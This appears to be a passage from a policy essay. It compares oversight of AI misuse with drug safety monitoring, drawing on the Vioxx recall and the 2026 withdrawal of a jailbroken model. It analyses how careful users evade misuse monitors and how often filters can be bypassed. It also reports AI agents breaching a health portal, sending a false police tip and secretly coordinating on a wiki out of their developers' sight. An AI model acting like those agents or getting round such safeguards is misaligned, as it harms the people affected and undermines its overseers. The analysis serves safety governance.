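Hazell and Shakir could say that doctors miss 94% of drug reactions because other researchers had looked for the reactions independently. Threat reports describe the cases that a provider caught, but don't give the share that it missed. They also cover only a selection of the caught cases. Anthropic says that the ones it published in September 2026 "aren't typical misuse" but its most notable and novel cases.

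A large number of bans can coexist with a serious problem. Anthropic notes that people who state a harmful purpose openly are often not very sophisticated, so a monitor that depends partly on stated purposes will catch careless users more easily than careful ones. Suppose that 100 people try to misuse a model, and the provider stops everyone it catches before they succeed:

| | People | Share caught | Chance of success if not caught | Expected successes |
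|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 90 | 80% | 2% | 0.36 |
| Careful | 10 | 5% | 50% | 4.75 |

The provider catches 72 or 73 of the 100 people, but monitoring lowers the number who succeed only from about 6.8 to about 5.1, a reduction in harm of only a quarter. These numbers are invented, but a provider that published only its ban counts could not show that its own results were better.

An absence of cases is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and says that safeguards greatly reduce their ability to do such harmful work. The safeguards may have driven malicious hackers away. One researcher working on dangerous forms of bird flu used only Anthropic's weaker models because stricter classifiers blocked the work on the stronger ones. But Anthropic would also have found no cases if hackers had got past the safeguards and escaped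 the monitoring.

A provider can estimate how many cases it missed by comparing its list with one compiled independently. Suppose it finds 100 hacking campaigns in a year that used its model. Security firms and police independently find 40, and 8 of those are also on the provider's list. The provider caught 8 of the 40, or 20%. If it was equally likely to catch any other campaign, there were about 100/0.2, or 500, in all. Epidemiologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many cases of a disease doctors have missed.

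The estimate is too low if campaigns that hide well from the provider also hide well from everyone else, which seems likely. The method also requires somebody to match the two lists, and outsiders can do that only with the technical traces that critics found missing in 2025. Anthropic included such traces for several cases in its 2026 report. In one, a Russian espionage group broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, and Microsoft had independently described the same technique in July 2026. Researchers can't calculate a rate from a single match, but they could start to with enough of them.

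A provider could instead have people read a random sample of conversations to estimate how much misuse its monitors missed. Because misuse is rare, the sample would have to be large. If 1 conversation in 100,000 is an attempt at misuse, reviewers would have to read about 3 million conversations to find 30 attempts, and they might not recognize the ambiguous ones. Providers can also stage attacks on their own monitors, but this measures the detection rate only for methods the testers know.

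### Two delays in 2026

In each of two incidents in 2026, an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, did something its developer had not intended. Both incidents show how long a company can take to detect and report harm even when no user is misusing the model.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to the November article *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

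In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called the two months it took to detect and report the incident "unacceptable".

The companies could monitor more easily here than they can with customers. They controlled the agents, had their own records, and had no person trying to deceive them. This suggests hidden misuse could take longer to find. That isn't certain, because a company may have watched its own agents less closely than its customers' accounts, and a single false tip is easier to miss than thousands of hacking requests.

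Part of such a delay can come after the company learns of the problem. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* that OpenAI stayed quiet for weeks about agents that had used a German wiki to coordinate with one another. A drug company that failed to report a serious new side effect for that long would normally have broken the law.

### Open-weight models

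None of this monitoring is possible when people run an open-weight model on private hardware. When people use open models alongside hosted ones, the hosted provider's records are also incomplete. One of the people Anthropic banned was building software to plan attacks on air defenses, and ran a second model on an internal network alongside Claude. The group in Yemen had built a set of simulation tools that did not need Claude. In both cases Anthropic could see only part of the work, and none of it after the bans. If strict monitoring pushes people toward models that nobody monitors, the strict provider will find fewer cases even though misuse has not fallen.

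The remaining evidence comes from outside. Victims notice stolen money or data, security firms examine the attackers' tools and servers, and police may seize a computer with a model and its records still on it. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, made public the case of a Chinese-speaking hacker who used DeepSeek to find targets and start attacks without human intervention. The hacker also worked manually, exploited seven flaws and caused confirmed damage. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and also runs them as a service, so the model's name does not show whether a provider could have seen the attack.

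Such evidence usually arrives after an attack has begun, and it overrepresents attackers who leave traces. Investigators can often show what an attacker did to a network but not whether a person or a model wrote the code, let alone which model. Analysts couldn't include these cases in a proportional reporting ratio, because the model, which takes the place of the drug, is unknown. The cases could still alert defenders to a new method of attack.

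### What developers have to report

Lawmakers have started to require some reports. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, after amendments that brought it closer to California's law. In the EU, the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines for developers that have signed it. The last row of the table gives the US rule for prescription drugs.

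| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of weights; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
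| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Large developers of the most advanced models | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of models with systemic risk | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches; violations of fundamental rights | From 2 days for critical infrastructure to 15 days for harm to health or property |
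| US drug law | Manufacturers | Serious side effects that the label does not mention | 15 days after learning of the case |

California's SB 53 is concerned with catastrophes, meaning single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. A drug company, by contrast, has to report a single patient with liver failure. The 2025 espionage campaign took place before the law applied, but nothing Anthropic published about it suggests damage on that scale, so the company would probably not have to report a similar campaign today.

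The EU's list is broader. The Code gives developers five days to send a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach, and it mentions cyberattacks. If that includes attacks on other organizations, a report on the espionage campaign would have been due halfway through Anthropic's ten-day investigation. The Code allows for this by letting developers send a brief first report and add to it as they learn more. However, according to *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026), the Code sets no deadline for the wiki incident. OpenAI promised to write its own rules for disclosing such events.

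None of the three AI laws clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, because the breach caused no deaths and happened in a country the laws don't cover.

All of these deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident or of its model's part in it. A law can therefore shorten the delay between discovery and disclosure, but it has much less effect on the delay before discovery, which is longer when a user hides the misuse. It could even lengthen that delay if companies respond by looking less carefully, as Stein and colleagues warned. The EU's Code tries to counter this by asking developers to search for incidents, including in police and media reports. California lets members of the public report incidents directly to its Office of Emergency Services, which helps only if they know a model was involved.

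### A new capability before any harm

Suppose an outsider posts a scaffold that makes a two-year-old model much better at breaking into hospital networks. The developer confirms the result in its own tests, and as far as anyone knows, no one has used the scaffold in an attack.

In California this is not a critical safety incident, since nothing has happened yet. The law does treat a model's behavior as an incident before it causes injury if the model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A useful scaffold doesn't meet that description. Large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new or substantially modified model, and regularly send summaries of the risks from their internal use to the state. The scaffold changes neither the model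 nor the way the developer uses it, so it could fall outside both duties. New York's law also ties its 72-hour deadline to an incident.

The EU comes closer to requiring a report, because such a scaffold can trigger the Code's requirement to update the risk report that the AI Office receives. But the Code sets no fixed deadline for that update, and the outsider doesn't have to tell anyone.

Drug law has a stricter rule for a comparable situation. If an American manufacturer learns that a batch it has shipped is contaminated or fails its specifications, it must inform the FDA within three working days, even if no patient has fallen ill. Manufacturers can follow this rule because every approved drug has a written specification, and a laboratory can test whether a tablet meets it.

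An AI model has no such specification for what it should be unable to do. A regulator could create one by naming a test and a maximum score, such as a success rate on a set of simulated network attacks, and requiring a report within days when any published method raises a released model's score above that limit. An adverse event defined by the harm it caused, as Bommasani and colleagues proposed, would not include this case. The test would also be useful for open-weight models, because anyone with a copy of the model can run it. It would not reveal who was misusing the model, but regulators would get a warning without first having to catch someone.

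## Whether a released model can be withdrawn or repaired in time

A warning protects people only if someone acts on it. The strongest action against a medicine is to take it off the market. The best-known withdrawal of recent decades is that of rofecoxib, a painkiller Merck sold as Vioxx.

### Vioxx, 1999 to 2004

The FDA approved rofecoxib in May 1999. Older painkillers such as naproxen block two related enzymes, one of which helps protect the stomach lining, so they can cause ulcers and bleeding. Rofecoxib mainly blocked the other enzyme.

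In November 2000, researchers published a Merck trial comparing rofecoxib with naproxen in about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Rofecoxib was easier on the stomach, but 0.4% of the patients taking it had a heart attack, against 0.1% of those on naproxen. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. Merck favored the second explanation. In April 2002 the FDA added the finding to the label, and rofecoxib stayed on sale.

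Spontaneous reports were unlikely to settle whether the painkiller caused heart attacks. Heart attacks are common among people old enough to have arthritis, so when a patient has one, the doctor has little reason to suspect the drug.

The deciding evidence came from a trial designed to test whether rofecoxib kept colon polyps from coming back. About 2,600 people took either the drug or a placebo. In the rofecoxib group, 46 people had a heart attack, stroke or similar event in 3,059 patient-years, compared with 26 in 3,327 patient-years in the placebo group. The risk was 1.9 times as high with the drug (95% interval 1.2 to 3.1), and there was about one extra event for every 140 people who took it for a year. Merck withdrew rofecoxib worldwide on September 30, 2004, about a week after learning of the result.

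The long delay came before that week. Peter Jüni and colleagues later pooled the trials of rofecoxib and found that the data available by the end of 2000 already showed 2.3 times the risk of a heart attack (95% interval 1.2 to 4.3). In 2005, David Graham of the FDA and colleagues estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The range is rough because they calculated it from national sales and an estimated increase in risk. Much of this harm occurred after the combined trial results already showed the danger.

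### Three days on sale

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was on sale for three days before the company had to withdraw it. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for general use and had the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the government had known about the release and had not objected.

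Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The times in the table are in US Eastern time and come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 11, night | Amazon shares its report with administration officials |
| June 12, morning | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model |
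| June 12, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| June 12, about 5:30 p.m. | The White House sends a letter imposing export controls |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| June 26 | The government lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a group of US organizations |
| June 30 | The government lifts the export controls |
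| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

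A source familiar with government officials' thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that the shutdown would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access. An administration official said other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On that reasoning, the particular flaws the Amazon researchers found mattered less than the fact that anyone had bypassed the safeguards on such a capable model.

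Anthropic replied that the technique gave access to nothing unusual. Fable 5 had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. In Anthropic's tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models the company tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

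Anthropic had also expected some bypasses. It had set its filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, letting through only those that looked clearly safe. It calls these blocked but mostly harmless requests a safety margin, and said the Amazon technique had reached the margin but not the dangerous abilities beyond it. This answers part of the government's concern, but it doesn't rule out that someone would have found a way to reach those abilities.

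Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report and sided with Anthropic. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line with what's actually in the research report". In her view, the report described ordinary defensive security work, and defenders cannot keep up with attackers unless AI models help with it. Anthropic gave her the report, so the company chose its own reviewer, but her criticism agrees with its test results.

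The repair was a new filter trained to recognize the behavior in the report. Anthropic says the filter blocks that technique in over 99% of cases and sends the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during everyday programming. Researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

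If a safeguard blocks 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting through at least once. The real risk is probably lower. Anthropic says that what gets through may lack the detail an attacker needs, and 99 blocked requests would give the company reason to examine the account. In July, the research group FAR.AI tested four leading models, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards held while those of two competitors broke for under $300 each.

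### How this differed from a drug recall

Merck withdrew rofecoxib after a trial found cardiovascular events in 46 patients taking the drug and 26 taking a placebo. The order against Fable 5 followed a demonstration by researchers, and there were no victims. Drug companies also recall contaminated batches before anyone falls ill, but they can check a batch against a written specification, and the government had no comparable public standard for Fable 5.

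Londoño (2026) argues in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* that the FDA at least has to decide on technical grounds, explain its decisions and allow appeals, while Anthropic had to negotiate in private. Londoño was writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes FDA-style approval of AI. According to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), the White House announced a framework in August for evaluating the most advanced models but did not publish it.

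Acting on a demonstration is sensible when the first real case could be a disaster. But a demonstrated bypass alone can't justify withdrawing a model, because almost any model would qualify, so the decision has to depend on what the bypass lets people do. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had got past the safeguards of every frontier model it tested.

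Withdrawing an AI model prevents only the misuse that attackers couldn't manage without it. A patient who stops taking rofecoxib avoids its effects on the heart, but an attacker who loses Fable 5 can switch to another model. Suppose 100 attackers would each succeed 30% of the time with a jailbroken model and 28% of the time with the next best one available. Withdrawing the first model prevents about two of the 30 expected successes. If the next best model would succeed only 5% of the time, the withdrawal prevents 25. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models reproduced the Amazon findings. If those results are right, the suspension prevented very little misuse by this technique, though it also removed whatever danger undiscovered techniques posed.

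The suspension also had a drawback that a count of prevented attacks leaves out. Mythos 5's partners were using the model to defend their systems, and they lost it for two weeks or more. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that over 100 US companies and agencies got it back first. Partners elsewhere had to wait longer.

Anthropic changed the product and brought it back 19 days after withdrawing it. It could do this by replacing a filter in front of the model, without changing the model itself. The 19 days include negotiations with the government, so the technical work may have taken less time. Merck could not alter rofecoxib's molecule to remove the danger and still have the same drug. In February 2005, an FDA advisory committee voted 17 to 15 that rofecoxib could return to the market, but Merck never brought it back.

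### Four questions about a jailbreak

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to say how serious the bypass was. When the controls ended, Anthropic proposed a scale, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts |
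| Breadth | It works on a single flaw | It works for many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes specialist knowledge, or a trusted researcher is keeping it secret | Anyone can find it online |

Capability gain and breadth describe what an attacker gets, and the other two criteria describe how soon the jailbreak could become a real problem. The sum of the four scores determines a level from 0 to 4, each several times more serious than the one before. A score of zero for capability gain ends the process at level 0. Assessors can raise the level, for instance when the developer has no quick fix, but they cannot lower it.

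Anthropic illustrated the first criterion in a draft it published in early July, using Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j. A jailbreak that led a model to that flaw before anyone else could find it would have been severe. The same behavior would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

The level therefore measures how much difference one jailbreak makes, not how much harm people can do in total. If open-weight models catch up with a jailbroken hosted model, the jailbreak's score falls to zero, but attackers remain just as capable. A score can also rise, for example if someone posts a secret technique online. A jailbreak needs a new score whenever the available tools change or a different number of people know about it, just as a record of past use becomes less useful when conditions change.

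By Anthropic's account of its tests, the Amazon technique would probably have been at level 0. The government might have disputed that, but with the scale both sides would at least have known to test first whether other available models could do the same. They would still have had to settle who does the testing, because a company that grades jailbreaks of its own model has an interest in low grades, as a drug company would if it alone graded its drug's side effects.

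CNAS would give that job to the government. It recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, and test them on models from across the industry. Its four criteria overlap with Anthropic's, but one is whether a jailbreak works only on a single question or also during long tasks that a model carries out on its own. As severity increased, the response would go from repairing the flaw, to limiting access to verified users, to shutting off public access.

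Outsiders also need somewhere to report what they find. Anthropic opened a channel for reports about Fable 5. It pays nothing, but researchers can tell other affected companies and can publish once they have agreed on timing with Anthropic. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programs entirely, although such programs have handled ordinary vulnerability reports for years.

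By November the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, had taken up the idea. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported that the Forum had proposed a rating system for jailbreaks modeled on CVSS, the standard scale for the severity of software flaws. The proposed system grades capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's criteria. It is still only a proposal, and no government is required to consult a score before acting.

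A scale for jailbreaks also leaves out better scaffolds, because using a scaffold does not bypass a safeguard. Its criteria could be adapted, since capability gain and ease of use matter just as much for a scaffold, but someone would have to decide to include scaffolds.

### Copies that nobody can recall

If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on June 9, people around the world would have had three days to download them before the export order arrived. Anthropic could have trained the same new filter, but nobody with a copy would have had to install it. The order could have stopped law-abiding companies from offering the model, but it could not have removed copies from private computers in other countries.

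A drug recall works partly because tablets run out. Even a patient who never heard the news about Vioxx would have finished their last bottle within weeks and found no more at the pharmacy. Opana ER stayed on sale for nearly five years after the first alert about injection, but once Endo stopped making the tablets, the supply had to end. A model's weights don't get used up, and anyone who has a copy can make more.

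The original developer can still take down its download page, and sites that host copies can remove them. This makes the model harder to find and may deter casual users. Cloud companies can refuse to run the model, which matters more for the largest models because few people own the hardware to run them. These measures make misuse harder, mostly for people with little skill or money.

Warning hospitals or banks that a released model can exploit a certain kind of flaw lets them look for that flaw in their own systems. If the model's weights are open, they can use the same model to search. But attackers may also learn from the warning what to try. A warning helps defenders most when they can act first, for example if the makers of the affected software hear before the public does. It helps much less with a biological threat, since nobody can make people immune in a few days.

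Stronger defenses protect against every model, including ones that nobody can withdraw. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other signatories published an open letter calling on governments and technology companies to act at once (Sabin, *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats*, 2026). The signatories warned of a "limited window" to prepare and named hospitals among the organizations that could soon be at risk (CBS News, *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*, 2026). Several of them sell the models or the defenses, so they have a commercial interest in the warning. Even so, preparation has to begin early, because a hospital can take years to replace old equipment.

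Developers can also use what people learn from one open-weight release to change the next. Moonshot removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, though K3 was already public. A developer could also offer a model only as a hosted service for its first six months. Users would then find many of the jailbreaks and better scaffolds while the developer could still withdraw the model, and the developer could use that evidence to decide whether to release the weights. Such a trial would not show what people could do with unlimited fine-tuning, so the developer would have to test that itself. The trial would delay the benefits of open weights, including for researchers who study safeguards.

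### Repair time and growth

Providers of hosted models can respond much faster than the drug system does, which helps greatly when capability grows gradually. Suppose better methods double the chance of successful misuse every six months. Over the 19 days that Fable 5 was unavailable, the chance would grow by only 7%, or by 27% if it grew tenfold every six months. If it doubled every six months, a delay as long as the one between the end of 2000 and the withdrawal of rofecoxib would let the chance grow about 180-fold, or until every attempt succeeded.

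A sudden jump is different, because harm can begin before anyone knows about the new method. The time during which people can exploit it is the time until someone notices plus the time until the provider blocks it or suspends the model. Suppose a provider can either leave its model online during a 19-day repair or suspend it within a day:

| Time until someone notices | Exposure with a 19-day repair online | Exposure with suspension in 1 day | Reduction |
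|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 21 days | 3 days | 86% |
| 90 days | 109 days | 91 days | 17% |

Acting faster helps much only when problems are also detected quickly, and in 2026 two AI companies took months to detect or report incidents with their own agents. Fable 5 was a favorable case because researchers found the bypass within three days of release and reported it, so no one had to find it by watching for misuse.

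Providers can improve detection while a model is on sale. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that Anthropic has used since June, in which Claude assesses each conversation for signs of misuse just after it responds. On Fable 5, the check flagged 94% of the high-priority conversations that a stronger and more expensive classifier had flagged, with a false-positive rate of 1%. It also uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. The 94% figure does not account for misuse that both the check and the classifier miss. And if 1 conversation in 100,000 is an attempt at misuse, a 1% false-positive rate produces about a thousand false alarms for each real case, so investigators depend on the priority score that comes with each flag.

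A filter can also offset some of the growth that comes from better elicitation. If it recognizes a request to build ransomware, it can block the request whether it comes from a person or a scaffold. This is harder when the scaffold divides an attack into steps that look like ordinary work. The provider can respond by blocking more ordinary work, as Anthropic did with its larger safety margin. Anthropic expects to keep blocking penetration testing, in which security staff attack their own systems, until it can better verify who is asking. But if every repair adds a few more false alarms, the model will gradually become less useful, and its provider will be under pressure to loosen the filter.

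Attackers also respond to repairs. Davies reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, and attributed such gains to engineering effort, not to more intelligent models. In January 2026, Anthropic reported a set of defenses that had withstood 1,700 hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of request. In February, the UK institute published a stronger method of attack, and by April the institute needed only six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to CNAS. In November, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that a single jailbreak attempt would get help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

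Fast repair also depends on the company choosing to do it. *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak for one DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, so the company had released the new model without fixing the flaw.

When providers do act, repair can keep misuse of a hosted model in check if the model's capabilities grow gradually, someone finds new methods early, and the first successes do limited damage. It cannot make up for a method that stays hidden for months or a first success that kills many people. Even after a perfect repair, attackers can switch to the next best model, and no provider can take the best open-weight model away from them. Moonshot said K3.1 Pro was weaker at hacking than closed models that had been public for at least three months. If open-weight models stay that close behind, repairing a hosted model may give defenders only a few months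 before attackers can do the same things with a model that nobody can repair.
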